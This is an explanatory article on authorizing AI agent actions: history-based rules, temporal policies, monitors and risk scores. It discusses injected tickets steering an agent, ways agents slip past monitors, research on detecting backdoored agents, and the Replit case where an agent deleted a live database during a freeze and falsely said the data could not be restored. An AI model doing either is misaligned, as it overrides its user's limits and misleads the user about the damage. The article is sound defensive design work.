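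This advice is sensible but comes without measurements. CSAgent's rules used many more attributes, averaging 26 per application on AgentDojo, 187 on a set of command-line tasks and 239 on a set of Android tasks. An application may need fewer, since a language model generated the lists and Gong and colleagues didn't test shorter ones. About 80% of the attributes changed slowly enough that the service didn't have to refresh them before every action. A long list may therefore add less overhead than its length suggests, but somebody still has to make sure that each value is right.

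The best indirect support comes from Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which a short report of a command's observed effects greatly reduced both harm and false denials. But they designed the matched pairs so that those effects determined the right answer. The five variants of the deletion request have the same limitation, since the right answer to each depends on a single fact chosen in advance.

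A company could learn more from its own traffic by using the log-only mode that AWS offers for its newer policies, which can include ordinary Cedar rules. This mode shows what a policy would decide before the company enforces it. After a few months, the log would show which attributes had changed a decision. The company couldn't safely drop all the others, since a backup check may never have refused anything only because no backup has failed yet.

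## Deciding by what the agent has already done

Suppose the operations agent exports the customer table at ten o'clock to look for duplicates, then emails an outside supplier at eleven about an invoice. The company allows both actions. But if the email contains part of the export, the company has leaked its customers' data, even though the clock, the change calendar and the backup log would look the same for a harmless email. To catch the leak, the authorization check has to take the earlier export into account.

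Many of the limits companies care about involve more than one action. A company may want somebody to approve a payment before the agent makes it, or to cap the total refunds in a day. A check that evaluates each request separately can only approximate such limits. It can forbid all email to outsiders, which blocks legitimate work, or allow all of it, which permits leaks. Similarly, a $50 limit on each refund does little to control the daily total if the agent can issue a thousand refunds.

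Before agents, access controls could generally treat each action separately because application code kept the steps in order, according to *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS article republished by HKU SPACE. With an agent, something other than application code has to keep track of the steps.

An event history also helps with the outsider's ticket, whose contents Conseca and Anthropic's classifier would never receive. A history rule needs only a record that the agent opened the ticket. Ordinary code checks that record, and nothing written in the ticket can make the code ignore it.

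### Consultants, applets and the call stack

The best-known history rule comes from finance. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash modelled the restrictions on consultants who advise competing companies. They sort files by company and put competitors in the same conflict class. Write *H* for the set of companies whose files a consultant has already opened, and *K*(*x*) for the conflict class of company *x*. She may open a file belonging to *x* only if

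*x* ∈ *H*, or *K*(*x*) ≠ *K*(*h*) for every *h* in *H*

Under a Chinese Wall policy, a new analyst can open any company's files on her first day. Once she reads a file from Bank A, she can no longer open files from Bank B, a competitor, but she can still open an oil company's. A colleague who starts with the same job and the same permissions might open Bank B's files first and lose access to Bank A's. Nobody could specify in advance which files either analyst may open, because that depends on which file each of them opens first.

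Brewer and Nash also restrict writing. A consultant who works for Bank A and the oil company could copy the bank's figures into the oil company's files, where a colleague who works for Bank B could read them. They therefore let her write to a company's files only if she hasn't read confidential data from any other company. This rule is severe, because a consultant with two clients can't write to either one's files.

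Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary applied the idea to downloaded programs in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (1998). At the time, browsers commonly ran small Java programs from websites the user knew nothing about. The usual checks were based on where a program came from or who had signed it. The paper's system, Deeds, also kept a selective record of what each program had requested. For example, a policy could let an unknown program either read the user's files or open a network connection, but not both. A program restricted this way can't send the files anywhere, so the user can run it without trusting its author.

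In *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003), Abadi and Fournet studied how rights change as parts of a program call each other. When part A calls part B, the computer adds B to a list called the call stack and removes it when B finishes. Java and Microsoft's .NET used stack inspection, which grants only the rights shared by all the code currently on the stack. This partly solves Hardy's confused deputy problem, because untrusted code can't gain a trusted library's rights by calling it.

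However, stack inspection forgets B as soon as B finishes. Abadi and Fournet illustrate the danger with a line from a trusted library:

```
m(); File.Delete(s);
```

If an attacker wrote *m*, it can change *s*, the name of the file to delete, and then return. Only trusted code is on the stack when the deletion runs, so the deletion goes ahead. Abadi and Fournet instead keep a running set of current rights and update it whenever a piece of code executes:

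current rights ← current rights ∩ rights of the code that just ran

Here is the difference when A and C may read and delete files but B may only read them:

| Moment | Code on the stack | Rights under stack inspection | Rights under the history rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A starts | A | Read, delete | Read, delete |
| A calls B | A, B | Read | Read |
| B returns | A | Read, delete | Read |
| A calls C | A, C | Read, delete | Read |

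Code can explicitly restore its own rights, up to those it started with, but it should do so only after checking whatever the less trusted code left behind.

The same problem arises with agents, because a tool's result stays in the conversation after the tool finishes. The company could assign rights to each source of text, so that reading an outsider's ticket would reduce the agent's rights to those of an outsider. This is the intersection rule for delegation, applied over time. Abadi and Fournet also cover programs that split into parallel threads. A new thread starts with its parent's current rights, and when two threads join, the program keeps only the rights they share. Similarly, a sub-agent launched after the agent read the ticket would inherit the restriction, and an agent that used results from a sub-agent that had read the ticket would be restricted too.

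### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Such a monitor sees one run of the program and doesn't know what will happen next or what might have happened instead. The policy must therefore be a test *P* that applies to each run separately, and the test must meet two conditions:

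if *P*(*τ*) is false, then *P*(*τσ*) is false for every continuation *σ*

if *P*(*σ*) is false, then *P* is already false for some finite beginning of *σ*

The first condition is needed because the program might stop at any moment, so a monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it. The second ensures a definite point at which to halt the program. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, meaning they forbid some identifiable bad event.

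Ordinary access control is a safety property, because the bad event is the forbidden operation. The rule that nobody waits forever for access is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove that somebody will never get access. The rule becomes a safety property if the company sets a maximum waiting time.

A monitor can't exactly enforce "the agent never reveals a customer's balance" either, but for a different reason. Whether an email reveals the balance depends on whether the email would have changed if the balance had been different, and the monitor can check only what actually happened. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks really enforce a stricter policy that also rules out some harmless behaviour.

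"No external message after reading confidential data" is a stricter policy of this kind. Schneider represents a similar one, for file reads and messages, as a machine with two states:

```
   start
     |
     v
 +-------+    reads confidential data    +---------+
 | CLEAN | ----------------------------> | EXPOSED |
 +-------+                               +---------+
 any other event:                        any event except an
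 stay CLEAN                              external message:

stay EXPOSED
```

The diagram has no arrow for sending an external message from the exposed state, so the monitor blocks any such message. However long the agent runs, the monitor only has to store which of the two states it is in. Because the monitor doesn't check what a message contains, the agent can't get around it by summarising or translating the data. But the monitor also blocks messages that contain none of the data, and it misses leaks through any channel the company forgot to classify as external, such as a shared document.

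A company can build a complicated policy from many small monitors like this one. Schneider shows that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies.

In *Edit Automata* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analyse monitors that can halt a program, suppress its steps or insert new ones. Suppose a transfer consists of a debit from one account and a credit to another, and the company wants either both or neither. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this, because whichever step comes first is a violation on its own. An edit automaton can hold back the debit until the agent requests the credit, then carry out both. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the delayed step, so it suits payments better than database searches.

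A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2013) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time. For example, a company might require an engineer to review every deletion within an hour. A monitor can detect a missed deadline, but it cannot prevent one by refusing an action. The company could instead forbid further deletions while a review is overdue. A monitor can enforce that rule because each deletion passes through it.

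### Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for writing history rules, in August 2026. It builds on Cedar, which gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood adds a `when temporal` condition that can refer to the event history. The Dogwood interpreter evaluates the condition and puts the result in the context record, which Cedar then uses to make the decision. In the four-part authorization function, history therefore becomes another context value. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

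The conditions come from a part of metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that a formula can refer to earlier events, "metric" that it can say how long ago they happened, and "first-order" that it can compare values, such as the stock in an approval and the stock in a sale. Two operators do most of the work. In the standard logic, at time *t* and with a window of length *w*:

- "Formerly *A*" is true if an event matching *A* occurred at some time *s* with *t* − *w* ≤ *s* ≤ *t*.
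- "*B* since *A*" is true if such an event occurred and *B* has held at every event after it, up to and including the current one.

AgentCore, AWS's hosted product, also has operators for counting events and adding up amounts. These examples are from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*:

| Operator | Example |
|---|---|
| `formerly within` | Transfer money only to an account the agent looked up in the past hour |
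| `since within` | Allow a transfer only if none has completed since the last approval |
| `count` | Refuse the fourth transfer in five minutes |
| `sum` | Refuse a transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 |

The history distinguishes requests, successful responses and errors, and it counts refusals as errors. A company can therefore react when an agent is refused and tries another route. In one of AWS's examples, the policy blocks transfers for three minutes after the agent is refused an account lookup.

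A rule can fail if it checks for the wrong kind of event. For example, a cooling-off rule might forbid a transfer within a minute of the last completed one, which it identifies by its "response" event. If the rule's author writes "request" instead, the rule matches the request it is judging and forbids every transfer. The choice of event also matters when an agent makes several calls at once, as discussed later.

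AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule for selling shares. At time *t*, the agent may sell *n* shares of stock *x* only if

the approval tool approved a sale of *n* shares of *x* at some time *s* with *t* − 1 hour ≤ *s* ≤ *t*

In Dogwood, `formerly within 1h` sets the time limit, and `context.input` refers to the stock and the number of shares in the current request. The agent can't satisfy this rule by claiming in the conversation that somebody approved the sale. But the approval works for any number of identical sales during that hour. A `since` condition can limit it to one. Suppose somebody approves the sale of 100 shares at 10:00:

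| Time | Request | Rule as written | With a single-use approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | Sell 100 shares | Deny | Deny |
| 10:20 | Sell 100 shares | Allow | Allow |
| 10:30 | Sell 150 shares | Deny | Deny |
| 10:40 | Sell 100 shares | Allow | Deny |
| 11:10 | Sell 100 shares | Deny | Deny |

AgentCore allows up to 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy, and time windows of at most 24 hours. The operator limit is probably the easiest to work around, since a company can split its restrictions across several `forbid` policies, much as Schneider combines monitors. The time limit is harder to work around. It rules out weekly spending limits, and it is too short for a consultant's conflict of interest, which can last for months. Under a 24-hour rule, an agent that read Bank A's file on Monday morning could open Bank B's on Tuesday afternoon.

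A daily limit covers the past 24 hours rather than resetting at midnight. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add calendar-based windows and rules about what must eventually happen. Schneider's monitor couldn't enforce such rules without a deadline.

Each history covers one session, the group of requests that share a session number. AWS also warns that `count` can't tell whether two approvals came from different people. The open-source language has an operator for counting distinct values, which a rule requiring two approvers would need.

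### The local engine

AWS first published Dogwood with an interpreter meant for trying out the language, not for production use. It later released the Dogwood Local Engine, which it uses in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents on a developer's computer. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a preview version for Macs with Apple silicon. The operating system confines the agent, and everything else it does goes through four enforcement points, for shell commands, Python code, tool servers and network traffic.

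All four write to the same event history, so the two-state machine for confidential data works across tools. If the agent reads a file from the customer-data folder with a shell command, a rule can then stop a Python script from sending anything over the web. With separate histories, the network gateway would have no record of the shell command.

The sandbox lets an agent keep running after it breaks a rule. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth post returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait before posting again. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who worked on Dogwood, gives other examples, such as letting an agent publish code only after the tests pass.

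If a developer gives the agent direct access to a file, however, reading that file doesn't go through the policy engine or appear in the history. The monitor would still list the agent as "clean" when it was actually "exposed". The developer can prevent this by making the agent reach sensitive files through the interpreters, but must know which files are sensitive. Brooker also concedes that Strands Box relies on more trusted code than simpler sandboxes do, and a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

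### A rule for the outsider's ticket

A ticket from an outsider may lead the agent to mark live accounts as inactive before it is told to delete inactive accounts. The simplest rule based on action history would forbid deletions for 24 hours after the agent reads any outsider's ticket, but it would wrongly block legitimate deletions when the ticket was harmless.

A better rule asks a person to look at the list. Suppose the company changes the deletion tool so that it deletes a numbered batch of accounts, fixed when somebody creates the batch. It also adds a review tool that shows a batch to an engineer and returns her answer. The rule for AgentCore could then be:

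```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"DatabaseTarget___delete_records",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:gateway/operations"
)
when temporal {
    !AgentCore::Action::"ReviewTarget___review_batch"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.batch: context.input.batch,
        output.approved: true
    }
    since within 24h AgentCore::Action::"TicketTarget___read_ticket"::response{
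        eventResource: resource,
        output.fromOutsider: true
    }
};
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The rule forbids the deletion if the agent has read an outsider's ticket in the past 24 hours and no engineer has approved this particular batch since then:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes batch 16 before reading any ticket | Allow |
| The agent reads a ticket from an outsider | Recorded |
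| The agent marks 40 accounts inactive and puts them in batch 17 | Recorded |
| The agent tries to delete batch 17 | Deny |
| An engineer approves batch 17 | Recorded |
| The agent tries to delete batch 17 again | Allow |
| The agent tries to delete batch 18 | Deny |

The fixed batches matter because the original request, to delete everything marked inactive, could cover more accounts by the time it runs. The agent could get the list approved, mark another 40 accounts inactive because of the ticket, and then delete those too.

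The company also needs ordinary `permit` policies for reading tickets, requesting reviews and deleting records. AgentCore records a refused call as an error, so without permission for the review tool, no approval could appear in the history. The tools must also share one gateway, because each condition matches only events on the same gateway as the current request.

A harmless ticket now delays the engineer by a few minutes instead of blocking the work. But the engineer has to check the accounts properly, and evidence from Anthropic's paid testers suggests that people often approve without looking.

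The rule also misses some routes to the same mistake. If somebody pastes the ticket's text into the chat, the agent never calls the ticket tool. And if the agent marks the accounts on Monday and receives the order on Wednesday, the ticket is outside the window but the accounts are still marked. The company could cover this by labeling each account whose status an agent changed after reading outside text. The label would be part of the system's state, so it would outlast any event history. Or the company could apply the rule to marking accounts instead, which would catch the mistake earlier, before a customer finds that the company has treated a live account as closed.

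### When restrictions accumulate

Rules based on history tend to take rights away as work goes on. In *Beyond Stack Inspection* (2007), Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann object that Abadi and Fournet's model can refuse a legitimate operation because less trusted code ran earlier, even if that code had nothing to do with the operation. In the example where `m()` runs before `File.Delete(s)`, the program loses the right to delete files whether or not `m` changed the file name `s`.

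Agents are likely to run into this often, since most of their work is reading. A support agent opens an outsider's ticket within minutes of starting work. If doing so removes its right to delete records for the next 24 hours, that right is practically useless, and the company has in effect gone back to fixing the agent's authority in advance, but with a more complicated system.

Pistoia and colleagues propose tracking influence instead of order, so their model considers all and only the code responsible for an operation. If *m* never influenced the file name, *m*'s limited rights don't matter. CaMeL's tags do something similar for agents.

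Tracing what influenced a tool call is hard with an ordinary agent, though. The language model writes the call with the whole conversation as input, and nobody can reliably say which sentence led to which argument. CaMeL avoids the problem only by keeping outside text away from its planning model. If influence can't be traced, the cautious choice is to assume that everything the agent has read may have influenced the call.

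Companies can also reduce the restrictions without tracing influence. Abadi and Fournet's model lets trusted code restore rights after checking what the untrusted code did, and the engineer's review in the ticket rule works in much the same way. A company can instead apply history rules only to the few actions that would do lasting damage, so an agent that has read a ticket can still answer customers and write reports.

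Another option is to divide the work between agents. One agent could read the tickets and pass a few fixed fields, such as an account number and a category, to a second agent that deletes the records and never reads the outsider's text. Under Abadi and Fournet's rule for joining threads, the second agent would still lose rights when it accepted the fields, unless ordinary code checked them first. Code can easily check a category against a list of permitted ones, but an account number is harder to check because a correctly formatted number can still be the wrong account.

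The consultants in Brewer and Nash's model face the same restriction. A firm that advises five competing banks needs at least five consultants, because no consultant may read more than one bank's files. Fresh copies of an agent cost much less than consultants, so a company can run one for each client. This keeps the clients' information separate only if the copies don't share memory, files or notes.

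### Losing the automated analysis

The other objection is that history rules are harder to check for mistakes. Cedar's designers kept the language simple so that a program could prove that a set of policies meets a requirement for every possible request, without trying each one. Progent's solver does something similar when it compares two policies. InfoQ reports that AWS built a separate language instead of extending Cedar because Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions. Temporal conditions can also take longer to evaluate as the event log grows.

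Two of AWS's own examples work separately but would cause such a mistake if a company copied both onto one gateway. The first lets the agent transfer money only to an account it has looked up, and adds a plain `permit` for lookups so that they appear in the history. The second allows lookups only after a transfer request, and needs a plain `permit` for transfers. Together, the two plain permits would allow every lookup and every transfer, so neither restriction would have any effect. Writing the restrictions as `forbid` policies would avoid this, since a `forbid` overrides every `permit`.

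A security team can still analyze the worst case for history rules, as it can for rules about system state. If the team assumes that every temporal condition has whichever value allows more, it is left with ordinary Cedar policies that allow at least everything the real ones do. The team can then see which tools the agent can never use. This doesn't help with questions about the order of actions, which are the reason for having history rules. In the share-sale example, it shows only that the agent may sell shares.

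AWS has also released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts policies for agents and uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how a team can see which recorded calls a proposed change would block before accepting it. Greenlight can deploy policies to AgentCore and Strands Box, but it's unclear whether its reasoning covers temporal conditions. AgentCore's log-only mode does cover them, so a company can see how a history rule would apply to real traffic before enforcing it. However, an agent may later try a sequence of actions that didn't occur during the test.

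Some history rules are simple enough to analyse completely. The state machine for confidential data has only two states. AgentCore allows at most 25 rules, and 25 two-state rules would have at most 2²⁵ combined states, or about 34 million. A computer can search that many for a sequence of actions that breaks a requirement. Time windows, running totals and comparisons between values add far more states, so a company that wants to check its rules exhaustively may have to give up some of these features.

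## Scoring how unusual a request is

A rule that requires a backup less than 26 hours old allows a deletion when the backup is 25 hours old and refuses it at 27, although the danger has hardly changed. A company might also accept a deletion with nobody on call, or with last night's backup missing, but not with both, and it can't write a rule for every such combination. Some security engineers would therefore use the facts to estimate the risk and base the response on that estimate. The agent carries out a low-risk deletion at once. For a riskier one, it waits for approval or does something more limited, such as moving the rows to an archive. The check refuses only the riskiest requests.

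A score can also add up weak signs of trouble. An agent that uses a new tool, reads more rows than usual and writes to an unfamiliar address may break no rule at any step, but the combination could be worth reviewing.

### Weighing need against risk

Risk-adaptive access control uses the estimated risk of a request to help decide whether to grant it. It grew out of a problem with sharing military secrets. US rules gave people a classified document only if they had the right clearance and a need to know its contents. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Department of Defense, reported that this system was so rigid that military users were avoiding it. Under the panel's alternative, described in Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the government would decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, then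 share more information until the risk reached that level. According to The Washington Times (2004), JASON wanted to assess the risk of each transaction, since showing somebody a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy.

McGraw (2009), in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a presentation from the US National Security Agency, asked whether accomplishing a mission can matter more than preserving the controls on information. His paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* describes a process that allows for this. The system estimates the risk from the people, the computers and their surroundings, then compares it with the level the policy accepts for that information. If the risk is acceptable, the policy may still require a need for the information. If the risk is too high, the policy determines whether need can override it. With *R* for risk and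 *N* for operational need, the result is roughly:

grant if (*R* ≤ *R*max and *N* ≥ *N*₁), or if (*R* > *R*max, the policy permits an override, and *N* ≥ *N*₂)

*N*₁, which can be zero, is the need required in ordinary cases, and *N*₂ is the need required for an override. Troops under heavy fire might therefore receive information that their clearances don't cover. The system stores each decision with its reasons so the information's owners can adjust the policy later.

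An agent's request can be urgent too. If the customer table is about to fill the disk and take down the online shop, deleting inactive rows is worth more risk than usual. But the agent shouldn't confirm the urgency itself, because an injected instruction could make any deletion sound urgent. McGraw's process lets another person or an automated service confirm the need, and here a disk monitor could do that.

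McGraw left open how to calculate the risk, and expected full implementation in 2016 or later. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, had already proposed a definition:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

The policy sets a soft and a hard boundary on this scale. It allows requests below the soft boundary, denies those above the hard boundary, and allows those in between with precautions, such as extra auditing or running the program in isolation.

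Here is a version for the record deletion, with invented figures. The company allows a risk below $10, asks a person between $10 and $40, archives the rows instead between $40 and $100, and refuses anything higher:

| Circumstances | Chance of a serious mistake | Damage | Risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, good backup | 0.1% | $5,000 | $5 | Allow |
| 02:30, nobody on call, good backup | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20 | Ask |
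| Afternoon, failed backup | 0.1% | $60,000 | $60 | Archive |
| Afternoon, failed backup, outsider's ticket | 1% | $60,000 | $600 | Refuse |

The last row didn't need its own rule. But it's easy to misjudge the chance of a rare event by a factor of ten. If the chance of a mistake on an ordinary afternoon is really 1%, the first deletion carries a risk of $50, and the agent should have archived the rows instead.

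Cheng and colleagues accept that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess about the future. They propose ranking requests by how likely misuse seems, assigning probabilities that rise with the ranking, and adjusting those probabilities with experience. To keep the formulas manageable, they divide the factors into small groups and treat the groups as independent. This can count the same evidence twice, for example when a stolen token makes both the network and the resource unfamiliar.

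Cheng and colleagues also propose giving each user a budget, like a credit limit. Users would pay the amount by which a request exceeds the soft boundary, so the 02:30 deletion would cost $10, and a user with $100 of credit could order ten of them. (JASON had suggested tradable access tokens, but according to Cheng and colleagues its report gave no way to calculate a token's value.) Users would spend carefully because the organisation would reward those who achieved the most with the risks they took. An agent has no salary or bonus, so the organisation would have to charge whoever launched it.

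### Learning what is normal for an agent

A company may have had too few serious mistakes to calculate a probability from them. A common substitute is a behavioural baseline, a record of what the agent normally does. Software compares new activity with the baseline and treats a large enough difference as a warning.

Some baselines are very simple. Elastic's *Entra ID Service Principal with Unusual Source ASN* rule flags a service identity when it signs in from a network it hasn't used recently. The rule runs every hour and gives each match a fixed risk score of 47.

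For a quantity such as the number of rows deleted in a job, the software can measure how far a new value *x* lies from the average μ, in units of the standard deviation σ:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

If the operations agent deletes an average of 40 rows per job, with a standard deviation of 10, a job that deletes 412 rows has a *z*-score of 37.2. A threshold of 3 would flag the job even if it was large only because Silva had put off the clear-out for a year.

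Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, calculated 51 features for each run of an agent, including the average delay between steps, the variety of tools, the number of distinct pairs of consecutive actions and the size of the outputs. Sanna's detector learned to separate normal runs from malicious ones, so it needed examples of both.

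An agent may also behave differently because it has a new task. *MI9* (2025), a proposed governance system, therefore keeps a separate baseline for each of the agent's goals, including how often the agent uses each tool. For measurements such as response times, it uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the old and new values together and checks whether the new ones tend to rank higher or lower. When an agent declares a new goal, *MI9* checks the claim against the agent's behaviour and outside information, because otherwise a compromised agent could escape its baseline by announcing a new task.

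### Microsoft's risk levels for agents

Microsoft sells Entra ID Protection, which scores agents. When a person signs in, a company can check their device and location and ask for a second proof of identity. Microsoft says an agent can get access without any of these signals, so the system relies on the agent's behaviour.

Four of the six detections concern the agent's own activity:

- It tries to reach resources it doesn't usually access.
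- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach something it has no permission for.
- It signs in on behalf of a user the system already considers risky.

The other two are an administrator's confirmation that somebody has compromised the agent, and a match with attack patterns known to Microsoft. Microsoft counts an agent as risky after a single detection. The agent's risk level can be low, medium or high, and Microsoft's standard policy blocks high-risk agents.

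All six detections flag activity after it happens, so an agent could finish a harmful deletion before its risk level rises. The risk level also applies to the agent rather than to a particular request, so a block stops the agent's harmless work too.

Microsoft says one of its detections for ordinary service identities takes 2 to 60 days to learn a baseline from features such as the network address, country, target resource and credential type. Even an authorized configuration change can trigger it. A copy of an agent that lasts three seconds can't build such a baseline, so its history would have to be kept under the agent's permanent registration.

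Microsoft's descriptions of these detections don't give miss rates or false-alarm rates. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) independently compared several other detectors, using security logs rather than agents, on 51 anomalous and 24 normal cases. OpenSearch's detector raised no false alarms but caught only 13 of the anomalies. A small Llama model from Meta caught 45 and wrongly flagged two normal cases. Twenty-four normal cases are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 10% of normal events would still have an 8% chance of flagging none of the 24.

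### A thousand false alarms

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. The detector catches nine of the ten and flags 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts are real, which is 0.9%. In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions it flags, the chance that an alert is real is

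*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching the tenth harmful action would barely change the result. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless action in 11,000. The rate measured for the Llama model is very uncertain, but it would produce more than 8,000 false alarms.

The detector may still be useful. If checking an alert takes $5 of staff time, the company spends about $560 for each harmful action it finds, which is cheap if the action would have destroyed customer records. But people who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may stop reading carefully. If reviewers stopped only 13.6% of the harmful actions they saw, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about one of the nine, at a cost of roughly $4,100 per action stopped.

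The graded response therefore matters as much as the detector. Refusing every flagged action would wrongly deny 1,000 actions, while archiving rows or keeping an extra copy does little harm when the alarm is false. The company can also score only its more dangerous actions. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 actions are deletions or messages to outsiders, and these include all ten harmful ones. A detector with the same error rates would then raise about 20 false alarms and catch nine harmful actions, so 31% of its alerts would be real.

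### Narrow tasks and new versions

An agent with one job should behave more regularly than an employee, who takes holidays, changes projects and works late before a deadline, and so should be easier to model. *TraceAegis* (2025) relies on this regularity. It extracts stable units from an agent's past runs and checks whether new runs meet the conditions for those units, though it was tested on a benchmark made for the system.

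*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how regular agents are by running 19 tasks ten times on each of six models. To score the similarity of two runs, it divided the number of changes needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from 1. For example, "look up, check, delete" and "look up, delete" differ by one step out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. Similarity averaged 0.87 for the order of tools, but only 0.69 for the arguments, which were scored with a similar measure. On vague requests, the averages fell to 0.79 and 0.52.

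The variation in arguments rarely affected whether the agent completed Yagubyan's tasks, since it was often something like a differently worded search. It could matter a great deal with deletions, because deleting inactive customers and deleting all customers use the same tools in the same order and differ only in their arguments. Yagubyan also suggests checking just the first two calls of a run, where 60% of the differences first appeared, but an agent often looks things up before it deletes anything, so this check could miss the deletion. His models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and he didn't compare them with people.

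Consistent behaviour isn't always correct either. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that four models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences on identical inputs. Consistency usually went with better answers, but on hard tasks, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were wrong. The mistake would count as normal in a baseline built from runs like these.

The best evidence that agents are harder to model comes from Sanna's experiment with six language models. A detector was right 92.7% of the time on the model it was trained on, but only 49.2% on the others. Half the runs were malicious, so guessing would have done as well. Timing features varied most between models, while the patterns of steps were fairly stable. When Sanna trained a detector on all six models and included the model's identity as an input, accuracy recovered to 90.6%. The attacks were simulated, and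 the experiment compared models from different makers, so an update to the same model might reduce accuracy less.

A company that changes models should therefore expect to rebuild its baselines, and for a while it won't have enough history to do so. It can at least test the change first. *RADE* (2026) proposes replaying a fixed set of requests through the old and new versions of a system and measuring how often they choose different outcomes:

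*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* returns for request *x*, such as authorizing an action or escalating it to a person. If 30 of 1,000 stored requests get a different outcome, *D* is 3% and somebody can inspect those 30. *D* would not count a case where the new version still authorizes the deletion but selects different rows.

On this evidence, agents are easier to model than people only while their task, tools and underlying model stay the same. Companies that update their agents every few months won't get much of that advantage.

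### The deletion at 02:30

A baseline would pass the 02:30 deletion if the operations agent runs every night, and flag it if the agent has only worked in the daytime, even with an engineer watching. The score depends on how unusual the hour is, not on whether anyone is on call.

Many detectors wouldn't use the hour. Microsoft doesn't list it among the features for agents or service identities, and Sanna's ten timing features measure things like delays and durations.

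A risk estimate can be more accurate if it includes the on-call rota. In the invented figures for the deletion, including it raised the estimated damage from $5,000 to $20,000. The response was to ask a person, but at 02:30 that means waking somebody or waiting until morning. Archiving the rows instead would let the agent finish its work. But a fixed rule can use the rota just as well once the company has connected it. The score is more useful when several smaller problems occur together.

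### Explaining a refusal and appealing it

If a rule blocks the deletion because the last good backup is 38 hours old, Silva can run a new backup and try again, or show that the log is wrong. A score of 0.83 gives her nothing to fix or dispute. Even from a named cause such as "unfamiliar resource access", she learns only that the agent did something new, which she may have asked it to do.

Some scores are easier to explain than others. Elastic's rule identifies the new combination of identity and network. A system like the one Cheng and colleagues propose could show how much each group of factors contributed. A classifier that combines 51 features is harder to explain. Microsoft's detection of suspicious sign-ins by service identities gives the investigator a time stamp rather than a particular sign-in event.

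Appealing against a rule also has different effects from appealing against a risk score. When the owner of the customer table grants an exception to the backup rule, everyone can see what she has permitted and when it ends. In Microsoft's system, an administrator who marks an agent as safe also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. This reduces false alarms, but a later attack that resembles the approved activity may go unnoticed. The administrator can instead dismiss the risk, which clears the current alert but still allows the system to flag the same behaviour again.

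A company can limit the harm from a bad score by letting scores only tighten decisions, for example by turning an allow into a request for approval. The security team can then work out the worst case from the fixed rules. But the company would have to give up McGraw's override, under which an urgent need can justify access that the rules would otherwise refuse.

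## What incidents and experiments show

Runtime context is worth collecting only if it prevents harm that the conversation and fixed permissions would allow. In the best-known accident with a coding agent, the user had already told the agent the relevant fact, so the accident doesn't quite show that runtime context prevents such harm.

### A freeze that existed only in the conversation

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and runs programs. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than a thousand executives. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

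The only record of the freeze was in the conversation, and nothing between the agent and the database enforced it, so the deletion command went through. The accident suggests that telling an agent about a freeze gives little protection when no enforcement point applies it. It is poor evidence that conversations leave out facts a check needs, because a separate model that read Lemkin's messages before each call might well have blocked the deletion.

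Fixed permissions would also have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent that can reach only the development copy can't delete live data, whether or not a freeze is in effect. This restriction suits an agent that writes programs, but not the operations agent, whose job is to delete live records.

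### A stolen token and a list of addresses

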